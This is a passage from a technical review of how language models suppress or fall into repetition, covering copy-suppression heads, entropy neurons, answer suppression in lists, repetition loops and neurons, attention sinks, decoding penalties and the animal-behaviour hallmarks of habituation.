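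Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also suppress copying. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", which a model can complete by repeating the false statement or by giving the answer it learned in training. When they mean-ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, the model switched to the false answer on 2.5 percent of the prompts where it had given neither answer before, compared with 0.3 percent when they ablated random neurons. Where it had given the learned answer, it switched on 0.4 percent of prompts, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons.

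Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. But the shifts are small, and in Phi-1.5 the neurons hardly protected learned answers. The experiment also always took the model's top prediction, which changing the temperature alone can't alter. The changes in its answers must therefore come from some other effect of these neurons, so they provide little evidence about whether controlling confidence prevents copying.

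*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats entropy neurons as adjusting output probabilities rather than working out how sure the model is of an answer. According to *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), Joshi and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on multiple-choice questions and found that calibration changes from layer to layer, with a correction phase in the late layers. L10H7 and the entropy neurons are both in late layers of GPT-2 Small, but this doesn't show that they cause such a correction.

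### Effect, origin and role

The evidence that L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident is good, apart from the one conflicting sentence. It is less certain that the head improves calibration, because it may correct too much. The overconfidence measure also pools all predictions, including the many that involve no copying. A more direct test would measure how often the tokens that L10H7 suppresses come next, and compare that frequency with the probabilities the model gives them with and without the head.

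McDougall and colleagues warn that calibration may be a side effect of negative heads rather than the reason they form. They write that if the heads form to suppress naive copying, it would be better to call them copy suppression heads than calibration heads.

Whatever led a suppression head to form, it can reduce the average loss only by lowering probabilities that were too high. We therefore can't use an improvement in calibration to determine which theory of its origin is right.

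GPT-2 Small already has entropy neurons, which adjust its overall confidence much as temperature does. This would be enough if the model's only problem were general overconfidence. But such an adjustment can't move "war" above "love", whereas L10H7 can lower only "love". This suggests that the head's particular contribution is to correct errors about copied words, although it may also have formed partly because it made the model less confident overall.

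The weakest claim is that L10H7 does nothing else. L10H7 raises the loss on almost as many predictions as it lowers it. If it only lowered the logit of one token, it would raise the loss only when that token came next, and the tokens it suppresses are unlikely to come next that often. Most of these changes in loss are probably small side effects. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so L10H7 writes something to the residual stream even when there is no copying to suppress.

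## How models avoid answers they have already given

When a language model is listing three Chinese cities and has already written "Beijing" and "Shanghai", both names are still correct answers, so whatever made it predict "Beijing" the first time should make it predict "Beijing" again. This prediction comes from facts stored in the model's weights, unlike the second "love" in the proverb, which would have come from copying.

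Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, considered two ways a model could avoid repeating an answer. In the first, some heads find the answers already given and steer later components away from them, much as subject-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John". In the second, which their evidence favours, the model raises the logits of all the answers it knows and then lowers the logits of those already in the text, as in copy suppression.

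### Promote, then suppress

Yan and Jia asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They kept only the cases in which all three answers were correct:

| Task | Subjects | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all correct | Mistral-7B-Instruct, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 12.6% | 9.9% |
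| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.6% | 11.0% |

The low scores for songs and films partly reflect obscure names and strict marking. "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the answer key had only "Mission: Impossible - Fallout". Yan and Jia analysed only correct answers, which excluded every case where a model repeated itself, so we can't tell whether suppression is weaker when a model does repeat an answer.

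They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention module and MLP at the last position before an answer, such as the one after "3." in a numbered list. Both models have 32 layers. Averaged over models and tasks, the process runs as follows:

1. In the middle layers, attention carries information about the subject ("China") to the last position.
2. From the middle layers onwards, MLPs use this information to raise the logits of all three answers, including those already written.
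3. From about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowers their logits.
4. MLPs at about the same depth lower those logits further.

In the final layers, attention and MLPs raise the logits of the answers again, especially those the model has not yet given. Yan and Jia suggest that these layers adjust the model's confidence.

The second step is the main evidence against steering. The MLPs still promote "Beijing" when the third answer is due, which they should not do if the model steers away from earlier answers. They may do this because an MLP has no attention to redirect. A name mover head copies less of "John" if it attends elsewhere, but once an MLP has recalled "Beijing", a later component has to cancel it.

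### Token Lens and attention knockout

The logit lens can show that a layer's attention lowers "Beijing", but not which earlier word the attention was reading at the time. Yan and Jia therefore introduced Token Lens, which isolates the part of an attention module's output that comes from one chosen word. For head i and word t, this part is

a(i, t) = Σ p(i, j) · v(i, j), where the sum runs over the positions j of the tokens in t.

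Here p(i, j) is the attention weight from the last position to position j in head i, and v(i, j) is that head's value vector at position j. The layer's output matrix combines each head's attention-weighted sum of value vectors, and the unembedding turns the result into logits. In the late layers, attention to an earlier answer gave that answer a negative logit, so the earlier "Beijing" suppresses a second "Beijing".

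MLPs can't read other positions, so Yan and Jia studied them with attention knockout. They set the last position's attention to a chosen word to zero in every layer and compared the MLPs' outputs before and after:

change = logits from the normal MLP output − logits from the MLP output under knockout.

A negative change means that the MLPs had been using information from the word to lower a token's logit. For earlier answers, the change in their own logits was negative from around layer 27. Yan and Jia conclude that MLPs amplify the suppression that attention begins. That is plausible, but the knockout removes all the information the last position gets from "Beijing", not just the suppressing signal, so the MLPs may be responding to other information from that word.

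For answers not yet given, the change was positive. An earlier "Beijing" therefore lowers its own logit and also helps the model recall "Guangzhou".

This double role makes the effect size that Yan and Jia report harder to interpret. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to chosen words, restores selected activations to their original values and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The recovery peaked at about 0.55 or higher, whether they added noise to the subject or to the earlier answers. Earlier answers clearly matter a great deal, but the figure combines their effect on recall with their effect on repetition. Yan and Jia do not report whether the model repeats "Beijing" when it can no longer attend to the first "Beijing", which would measure the suppression more directly.

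Token Lens also adds up all the heads in a layer, so it doesn't show whether a few specialised heads do the suppressing. Yan and Jia separately counted how often each head strongly raised or lowered the subject or one of the answers. Heads that often raised one of these tokens also tended to lower one of them, so Yan and Jia infer that recall and suppression may not be independent. But a head could count as doing both by raising "Guangzhou" while lowering "Beijing", and heads with large outputs will pass both thresholds more often whatever their function.

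### Choosing from a list in the prompt

Models use steering when the possible answers are already in the text. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the name task with one in which GPT-2 Medium reads about three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one. About 78 percent of the most important heads were the same in both tasks. The inhibition heads, the counterparts of GPT-2 Small's subject-inhibition heads, were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one. Adjusting four heads to make the circuit work as it does in the name task raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6 to 93.7 percent.

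GPT-2 Medium also has a head, L19H1, that attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. It was the most important head for the model's preference for the correct name. The model therefore both steers copying away from the repeated name and directly lowers its logit.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) split the weight matrices of GPT-2 Small's inhibition heads into one-dimensional parts. They found that one or two parts of each head carry most of its signal to the name mover L9H9. By scaling one part of L8H10's output, they could make the name mover avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were. This suggests that the signal works like a pointer to a position in the text, whereas the head L10H7 finds its target mainly by the identity of the word.

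On OpenWebText, the inhibition heads were most active in lists and other settings where a repeat would be wrong. In comma-separated lists, for example, they attended from the commas to the items already listed.

To test this with more items, the researchers gave the model a list of objects, then a shuffled list with one object missing, and had it name the missing one. The inhibition heads attended to all the objects that had occurred twice. The researchers could direct the name mover to a particular object by setting three parts of the signal by hand, although this began to break down at nine or ten objects. Setting the signal this way raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent with three objects, and to about 51 percent with eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the settings, so the gain shows that the signal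 controls which object the model names, but doesn't show that the model could have found the answer by itself.

### When a repeat is right

A model that avoided every repeat would fail on sentences where a repeat makes sense. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) tested people and 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on such sentences. Suppose the first sentence says that Ana will move to France or Germany for work, or Italy or France for love. The next sentence, "She will move to France or Germany or Italy or", can then reasonably end with "France", because the two mentions stand for different possibilities. In the control condition, the first sentence only lists the countries and names one twice, as in "Ana keeps thinking about France, Germany and Italy, but especially France".

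People completed the sentence with the repeated item in 72.3 percent of cases in the first condition and 28.2 percent in the control. Most models with more than about 400 million parameters also favoured the repeated item in the first condition, while smaller ones did worse.

Boguraev and colleagues report that models generally avoided the repeat in the control, but they describe their measure both as how often each of the three items is the model's most probable next token and as which of the three has the highest probability. All three items have already appeared in the sentence, so the second measure would show which one a model is most likely to repeat, not whether it avoids repeating.

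They also tested whether the model represents the two mentions of "France" differently. They took the model's activations at each mention and inserted them into a sentence that broke off after an ambiguous "France". Activations from the "France" associated with physics made the model more likely to continue with physics, and likewise for maths. The activations for the same token can therefore carry different information in the two positions.

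Boguraev and colleagues then examined nine heads in Llama-2-7B that earlier research had identified as the most important induction heads for repeating a sentence. When the model had to choose the final item, these heads attended strongly to the second "France" of the first sentence if both sentences gave the items in the same order. They did not do so in the control, and their attention was much weaker when the second pair in the first sentence was reversed from "Italy or France" to "France or Italy".

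The control result is better described as weaker copying than as suppression of copying, the description Boguraev and colleagues give. They show that copying heads do not attend to "France", but do not examine whether any head lowers the logit for "France". Ordinary induction would explain most of the pattern. The second sentence breaks off after "Italy or". In the matching condition, "Italy or" has already occurred, followed by "France", so an induction head has something to match. In the control and in the reversed order, "Italy or" has not occurred before. One of the paper's reviewers proposed a control with the same "or" phrases but without the two purposes, which would have distinguished between the two explanations. Boguraev and colleagues did not run it because they expected readers to infer two separate possibilities from such a sentence anyway.

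GPT-2 Small was one of the 12 models, so it would be easy to measure what L10H7 does with these sentences. If the head responds to signs of copying, it should lower "France" more when the repeat is right than in the control, because earlier heads copy "France" more strongly when the repeat is right. A head that lowered only inappropriate repeats should lower "France" more in the control.

### Repeats in supposedly random sequences

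Chat models also avoid repeats that should occur by chance. The evidence here comes only from what models write and doesn't identify the components responsible. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for ten random integers from 0 to 10. Truly random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base model, trained only to predict text, also produced three repeats most often. All the versions trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences most often produced none.

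When West and Potts asked for each integer in a separate prompt, the same further-trained versions strongly preferred 7. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar result for integers from 1 to 100, where the model picked 42 in 78 percent of 200 separate calls. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that single choices became less uniform after tuning in all 15 usable pairs. These models therefore have no general preference for variety and avoid a number only when their earlier use of it is in the context.

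Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model chose between two letters ten times, with stated probabilities, and could see its earlier choices. When the probabilities were equal, five of the models switched letters between consecutive choices 80 to 99 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from independent choices. The sixth, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, switched only 41 percent of the time.

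When one letter was supposed to have a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences and Qwen3.8 in 41, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A simple penalty on used tokens would not produce this, because the model has to keep choosing the more likely letter while counting how often it has chosen the other. Foster's models also wrote out their reasoning before each choice, so they could have done the counting in the text.

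The cause of the behaviour that West and Potts found is harder to guess. The Llama 3.1 base model repeats numbers about as often as expected by chance, so any suppressing heads it acquired in its original training do not by themselves make it avoid repeats. The later training may have strengthened such heads, or it may have taught the model to treat a random sequence as a list of different items.

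### One algorithm or two

Answer suppression in the listing task fits the definition of copy suppression fairly well. The model predicts "Beijing" from recall, but McDougall and colleagues require only that earlier components predict a token that already appears in the context. A head like L10H7 could therefore prevent repeated answers without any information about lists or which words were answers.

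Yan and Jia's results for the subject, "China", support this. Attention to "China" raises its logit in the middle layers and lowers it from about layer 28, when suppression of earlier answers also begins. "China" was never one of the answers, so a mechanism that only tracked answers would not lower it. A general rule against predicted words that appear in the context would lower both "China" and the earlier answers. But the model may also be suppressing "China" because it is not a city and is therefore the wrong kind of answer.

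The alternative is that some heads respond to the fact that the model has already given "Beijing" as an answer, whether or not it is about to predict it again. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small make this plausible, since they mark items already listed and do so by position. Two changes to the listing task could separate the explanations:

- Remove the prediction but keep the answer. At the last position, one could subtract the part of the residual stream that lies along the unembedding vector for "Beijing" just before the late heads form their queries. If they then attend less to "Beijing", the prediction was at least part of the trigger. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because L10H7 also responds to signs of copying outside that direction.
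- Keep the prediction but remove the answer. The prompt could begin with "My sister lives in Shenzhen" and then ask for three Chinese cities. MLPs should raise "Shenzhen" as a possible answer. Copy suppression would lower it in the late layers because it is in the text, while a mechanism that tracked answers would leave it alone.

Neither test shows whether the model uses the same heads in lists and in ordinary text. To find out, one could mean-ablate the heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time, as in *Copying Before Suppression*, and look for those whose removal makes a second "Beijing" more likely. If these heads also make copied words less likely in ordinary text, the model probably uses the same algorithm for both. Self-repair could mask a single head's contribution, so the experiment should also measure each head's direct effect on the logit of "Beijing".

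## Why models still fall into loops

The models in the previous section avoid naming "Beijing" twice in a list of three cities, but a model writing a longer text can repeat the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a 750-million-parameter model continues an article about a crater near the Moon's south pole. The model writes one new sentence about the crater's age and one about its location, then repeats the second sentence for the rest of the text.

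### Repetition that feeds itself

A model supplies only probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding chooses each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that decoding methods that look for the most probable text often produce bland or incoherent writing or get stuck in loops, even with good models. It proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p.

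Xu and colleagues then measured how a loop strengthens. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability their model gave each token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They did this with 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens. More than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off.

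Sentences that started with a higher probability gained probability faster and reached a higher maximum. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it produces the sentences to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

Xu and colleagues contrast this with human writing, where only about 0.02 percent of sentences in their Wikipedia collection directly repeat the one before. That figure doesn't prove that the model is overconfident inside a loop. Overconfidence there depends on f from the section on calibration, which is how often a sentence appears again once it has appeared several times in a row. Texts with such runs are rare, but many of them are probably templates, lists or spam, where another copy is likely. A model trained on such text could be well calibrated and still loop, because these runs come up far more often in greedy decoding than in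 real text. Xu and colleagues did not measure f, so this is only a possible explanation, and it fits models trained on web text better than their own, which was trained only on Wikipedia.

Sampling helps because a loop continues only if every draw picks the repeated token. If a cycle is 25 tokens long and each token has a probability of 95 percent, sampling from the full distribution completes another cycle only 28 percent of the time, while greedy decoding always completes it. At 99 percent per token, sampling completes the cycle 78 percent of the time. Because repetition raises these probabilities, sampling works much better early in a loop than late.

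Evidence on newer models is patchy. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and had them generate up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. The 70-million-parameter model fell into a loop in 98.9 percent of cases, the 1.4-billion model in 82.5 percent and the 6.9-billion model in 83.1 percent. We can infer little from these rates about everyday use in 2026, because these are base models from 2023 and most chatbots use sampling.

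*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models sometimes produce long, redundant reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3, and they can get caught in repeated cycles of reflection. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers understand the causes much less well in reasoning models than in ordinary text models. No one seems to have published how often the leading models of 2026 loop under normal settings.

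### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that become more active when a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. A text counted as looping if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, and the loop began where the sequence appeared for the second time. Each neuron n then received the score

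Δ(n) = ā(n) − a(n),

where a(n) is its average activation over the 30 tokens before that point and ā(n) its average over the 30 tokens after it. Hiraoka and Inui call the neurons with the highest scores repetition neurons.

Only a small fraction of neurons scored high, and the highest-scoring ones in Gemma-2B became more active as the loop went on. In all four models, the last layer contained the most repetition neurons, with a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect the repetition and the last-layer neurons drive the copying.

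Researchers tested whether these neurons cause loops by setting their activations to zero from the start of the loop in 100 new texts per model. This removed up to 25 percent of the loops, or 35 percent with the best settings. Switching off randomly chosen neurons removed fewer.

They also did the reverse, adding 1 to the neurons' activations in texts that did not loop. In one example, about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence, then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons promote copying from the context, not just tokens that are easy to repeat. But adding 1 to random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer, so a model may start repeating itself whenever something disturbs its normal processing.

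A high Δ score shows that a neuron responds to repetition, but the neuron may not promote it. In GPT-2 Small, for example, entropy neuron 11.2378 is strongly active on repeated passages and keeps the model from becoming too confident there. Such a neuron would score high even though it works against copying. If some of the repetition neurons are like this, switching them all off removes neurons that restrain repetition along with those that promote it, and the 25 percent figure understates the effect of the promoting neurons.

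Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) approached the same problem differently in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's activations that represent repetition.

### The link with induction heads

Induction heads are the obvious candidates for starting a loop, since they copy whatever followed the current token last time. Hiraoka and Inui compared which layers contain induction heads and repetition neurons. In Gemma-2B, both peak in the same two places, but induction heads are most numerous in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in the last layer. The researchers found no strong match in Pythia or Llama. Some early peaks in repetition neurons coincided with heads that attend to previous copies of the current token, much like duplicate-token heads.

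Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested the connection by removing both in Llama-3.1-8B. The model saw ten labelled examples and then had to say whether a new item followed a pattern. In one task, "X H X H" has a repeating pattern and "Z E W F" has none. The measure was recall, the share of patterned items that the model labelled correctly:

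| What they removed | Fall in recall, across five tasks |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 2 to 7 points |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers | 38 to 68 points |
| The 3 percent of heads with the strongest induction pattern | 53 to 77 points |
| Those heads and the late neurons together | Over 90 points in three of the tasks |

Doan and colleagues conclude that the two form a cascade, in which induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. The last row fits that idea poorly. If the heads acted only through these neurons, removing the heads would already eliminate the neurons' contribution, and removing the neurons as well should do little further harm. The extra damage suggests that the heads and neurons work partly in parallel, although a cascade could also produce it if some of its heads and neurons were not removed.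 Recording the neurons' activations after removing the heads would test the cascade directly, and Doan and colleagues say that tracing activations would strengthen their account.

Removing the induction heads also raised recall on items without a pattern by 3 to 38 points, so the model was answering "no pattern" more often in general. This shift may explain part of the fall in recall on items with a pattern.

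The tasks involve recognising patterns, so Doan and colleagues also looked at actual loops. They took 100 looping texts and removed components of the model from the point where each loop began. Removing the top 3 percent of induction heads sharply reduced loops, but removing more heads brought some loops back, and removing random heads also helped to some extent. Removing late repetition neurons cut loops by up to 40 percent, but it also lowered translation scores by about 4 to 12 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, which compares a translation with a human one. Removing the middle-layer neurons also reduced loops and lowered the score by less than one BLEU point, so Doan and colleagues recommend intervening in the middle layers.

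The ablations by Doan and colleagues support a role for induction heads in repetition, but they don't show that these heads leave the others almost no influence. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made that stronger claim in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, where they argued that induction heads come to dominate the logits during repetition. They called this tendency toxicity and proposed regularising the heads to limit it. The lead author withdrew the paper in December 2025, so it should not count as evidence.

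### Two ways into a loop

Mahaut and Franzon asked whether all loops have the same cause. They built two sets of prompts from the openings that had made Pythia 1.4B loop. The natural prompts contained ordinary text up to the point where the loop begins, and the example prompts contained only the repeating sequence, written twice. Both sets made the model produce the same loop, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop started.

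After natural text, the model was confident in the loop from the first cycle. After the examples, it was much less confident at first, but its confidence rose quickly around the second cycle. The design partly explains this difference. Mahaut and Franzon chose the natural prompts because the model's top predictions after them formed the loop, while the example prompts start mid-sentence with no preceding text.

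They then estimated how much each attention head contributed to the next token of the loop compared with the most likely token that would break it. Two heads, L4H4 and L9H9, promoted the loop token in both conditions, but after natural text their contributions peaked only at the second cycle, when the context contained enough copies to act as examples. L8H12 promoted the loop token only after natural text, and L10H2 did so mainly after examples. Many heads each contributed a little after natural text, whereas after examples a few contributed a lot and most contributed almost nothing.

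Random sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. When the prompt contained several cycles, loops from examples kept almost the same wording even at high values of p, while loops from natural text changed their wording more. With only a few cycles and p below 0.5, almost every text in both conditions still looped, though often with different words.

The most likely explanation is that loops start in different ways and then come to depend on the same copying. Natural text leads the model to generate a sentence that has very high probability. Once that sentence has occurred a couple of times, the heads that copy from examples can keep the loop going, as Mahaut and Franzon also suggest. In the 70-million-parameter model, the same two heads were responsible for most of the repetition in both conditions, so the difference between the conditions may appear only in larger models.

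### What suppression heads do in a loop

GPT-2 Small has a head, L10H7, that suppresses copied words, and one would expect it to act most strongly in a loop. No study seems to have tracked this head, or any other known copy suppression head, through a loop that the model itself generated.

Mahaut and Franzon provide the closest measurement. In loops that start from examples, a few heads push the output away from the loop, and their number and strength grow with each cycle. The strongest reaches −0.18 on a scale where L4H4, which promotes the loop, reaches 0.15. In loops that follow natural text, no head pushes notably against the loop. Mahaut and Franzon call the role of the opposing heads uncertain and do not identify them as copy suppression heads.

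Their method makes the result hard to connect with suppression. They passed each head's output through a map that they had trained to match the model's final predictions, and then compared the two tokens. That is different from a direct effect. A head that writes against "love" also reveals that the model is predicting "love", and a trained map could reverse the sign to make use of this information. A copy suppression head might then appear to favour the loop. (The printed formula for the comparison also could not produce negative values, so the scores probably come from a slightly different calculation.)

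L10H7 acts against copying when a whole sequence repeats, as its high anti-induction score showed. But that test used sequences of random tokens that the researchers repeated, and it doesn't show whether the head's effect grows over many cycles or whether removing the head would make loops more common.

Three features of these mechanisms could explain why suppression fails to break a loop:

- Greedy decoding ignores any change that leaves the top token on top. If the repeated token has a probability of 95 percent and its nearest competitor 2 percent, a head has to lower the repeated token's logit by about 3.9 before the output changes. Entropy neurons can't help here at all, because they shrink all the logits together.
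- A head's attention weights add up to one, so its suppression has a ceiling. Once L10H7 puts nearly all its attention on earlier copies of a word, more copies can't add much. The same limit applies to each copying head, but a model usually has many more of those.
- If another copy really is likely after several copies in a row, a head that broke the loop would raise the average loss, so training would not favour it.

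These are inferences from how the components work, not experimental results. Measuring L10H7's direct effect at every cycle of a few hundred loops would test the second one, and repeating the loops with the head mean-ablated would show how much its suppression matters.

### When a repeated word drifts into other text

A model told to repeat one word may do so for a long time and then begin to write something unrelated. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a failure to distinguish a long run of one word from the start of a text.

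The explanation begins with attention sinks. In many models, the first token of a text receives far more attention than its meaning justifies. A head with nothing useful to read still has to put its attention somewhere harmless, and the first token serves this purpose. In Llama-2, a sink forms in three steps:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has no other token available and can attend only to itself. This gives it a distinctive output.
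2. In the next layer, one or two MLP neurons respond to the mark and add a very large vector to the residual stream at that position. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons.
3. The large vector attracts attention in later layers.

The first step really detects whether a position has anything different to attend to, which a long run of one word can imitate. Suppose that k other tokens come before the run and that a head gives each of them the attention score a. The run contains n copies of the word, each with the score b. The share of attention that goes to the other tokens is then

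k·e^a / (k·e^a + n·e^b).

With the invented values k = 10 and a − b = 3, the other tokens receive 95 percent of the attention when there are 10 copies and 17 percent when there are 1,000. Their share approaches zero as n grows. In these models a token's position affects only the attention weights, not the vectors that the head adds up. So the head's output at the last copy approaches its output for the word alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the whole transformer.

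The sink neurons then respond to the repeated word as they would to a first token. Many positions become sinks, attention goes to the wrong places, and the model stops following the instruction. Setting the sink neurons to zero in Llama-2 shrank the large vectors at the first token and throughout the run of repeated words. The number of copies needed to create a sink ranged from 450 in Llama-1 to 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

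This doesn't resemble tiring much, because the sink neurons become more active with repetition and copying still works. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-1 moves from the word "poem" to a passage about the United States in the 19th century, then gets stuck repeating that passage. Yona and colleagues' explanation doesn't involve L10H7 or any other suppression head. They could prevent the drift by holding one sink neuron at its normal value, which changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points.

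This explanation is incomplete. Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in all four models they examined, but the way the first layer detects the first token was specific to Llama-2. Some tokens, such as "dust", never became sinks in Llama-2 however often they occurred. The paper also does not explain why the unrelated text sometimes resembles passages from the training data.

### People and GPT-2 on repeated passages

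People also expect a repeated passage to continue as it did before, but they remember it less exactly than models do. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people five short passages from spoken stories, each two to four times in a row. The words appeared one at a time, and at certain points the participants guessed the next word. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small, which they had adapted to read whole words, the same words to predict.

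On the first showing, the share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated strongly with GPT-2's accuracy on it (0.87). For one passage, the correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 became almost perfect after one showing. This partly explains the low later correlations, because there was little variation left in GPT-2's accuracy to compare with people's.

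Vaidya and colleagues found that attention of the induction type appears suddenly in the sixth layer, the layer that contains the induction head L5H1. To make GPT-2 forget more as people do, they added a term to each head's attention scores that depends on the distance k between two words:

B(k) = α·k^(−exp(β)).

The researchers fitted α and β to people's guesses on one passage and tested the result on the others. Changing the sixth layer this way raised the correlation on later showings by 0.2 and lowered it on the first by only about 0.03. But it also raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on new text by more than 40 percent. Changing the ninth layer gave a larger improvement and raised perplexity by about 15 percent. Exact recall of distant text therefore helps GPT-2 predict ordinary language, even though this ability also makes loops easy to sustain.

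### Penalties outside the model

One remedy for loops changes the model itself. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on sentences repeated many times over, with a loss that teaches it to expect each new copy less than the last:

loss = −ln(1 − |p(n) − λ·p(n−1)|),

where p(n) is the probability of a token in the nth copy of its sentence. The loss is zero when p(n) equals λ times p(n−1), so with λ = 0.5 the model should halve the probability at every copy. They mixed this with ordinary training, so that the model could still repeat names and set phrases. Loops became rarer and ordinary prediction did not suffer. The fine-tuned model's aversion to repetition is its own, since it lies in the weights, but it comes from a loss designed for the purpose.

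Most remedies leave the weights alone and change the decoding. Besides sampling, a program can forbid any sequence of, say, three tokens from occurring twice, or it can apply a repetition penalty. The best-known penalty comes from a 2019 paper by Nitish Keskar and colleagues, which Hiraoka and Inui list among the remedies for repetition. It divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a constant θ greater than 1, before the softmax:

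z′(i) = z(i)/θ if token i has appeared, and z′(i) = z(i) otherwise.

Common implementations multiply negative logits by θ, because dividing them would bring them closer to zero and make the tokens more probable.

In the earlier example, "love", "war" and "peace" had logits of 3, 2 and 0. With θ = 1.2, the penalty lowers "love" to 2.5, and it remains the top prediction at 59 percent. If all three logits had been 10 higher, the original probabilities would have been identical, but the penalty would lower "love" from 13 to 10.8 and "war" would win with 69 percent. The strength of the penalty thus depends on the overall level of the logits. Another common version avoids this by subtracting a fixed amount for each earlier occurrence:

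z′(i) = z(i) − α·c(i), where c(i) is the number of times token i has appeared.

Either penalty can produce text that looks like the result of copy suppression, but it lowers every token that has already appeared, whether or not earlier layers are copying it. It lowers "the" and "of" just as it lowers "Beijing". In the name task, the subtracting version would lower "John" more than "Mary", whereas L10H7 lowers "Mary" more.

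Decoding settings may therefore be the reason a chatbot avoids repeating itself. To measure the model's own suppression, researchers have to read the logits before any penalty changes them.

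## What habituation is

Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus, where the decline is not caused by tired muscles or less sensitive sense organs. Someone who moves next to a railway line soon stops noticing most of the trains, although their hearing is as good as before. We need to know how animal researchers use the term before we can judge whether copy suppression is a form of habituation.

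### The ten hallmarks

Thompson and Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation in 1966. In August 2007, researchers who study habituation in many species met to revise the list. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) presents the revised list, which substantially changed only a few of the nine and added long-term habituation as a tenth. The table follows a shortened version of the revised list in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014).

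| Hallmark | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Decline | The response weakens with repetition and then levels off |
| 2. Spontaneous recovery | The response returns at least partly when the stimulus stops for a while |
| 3. Potentiation | After several rounds of repetition and recovery, the decline becomes faster or deeper |
| 4. Frequency | More frequent stimuli cause a faster or deeper decline, and also a faster recovery |
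| 5. Intensity | Weaker stimuli cause a faster or deeper decline, and very strong ones may cause none |
| 6. Hidden accumulation | Repetition can still have effects after the response has levelled off, such as delaying recovery |
| 7. Stimulus specificity | The decline carries over only partly to other stimuli of the same kind |
| 8. Dishabituation | A different stimulus brings back the response to the original one |
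| 9. Weakening dishabituation | The different stimulus loses this effect when it is repeated |
| 10. Long-term habituation | Some effects last for hours, days or weeks |

In the original list, as summarised in Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, the response usually declines as a negative exponential, steeply at first and then levelling off. That list also emphasised that habituation generalises to other stimuli, while the revised list emphasises its specificity. Both describe the same pattern, in which the decline carries over more to similar stimuli than to different ones.

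Sharpless and Jasper observed several hallmarks of habituation in sleeping cats, whose brain waves change when a sound arouses them. After many repetitions, a 500-hertz tone no longer aroused the cats. A 600-hertz tone didn't either, but a 1,000-hertz tone still aroused them strongly. The response to the original tone recovered over minutes or hours of silence, and a sudden, strong stimulus of a different kind could also restore it.

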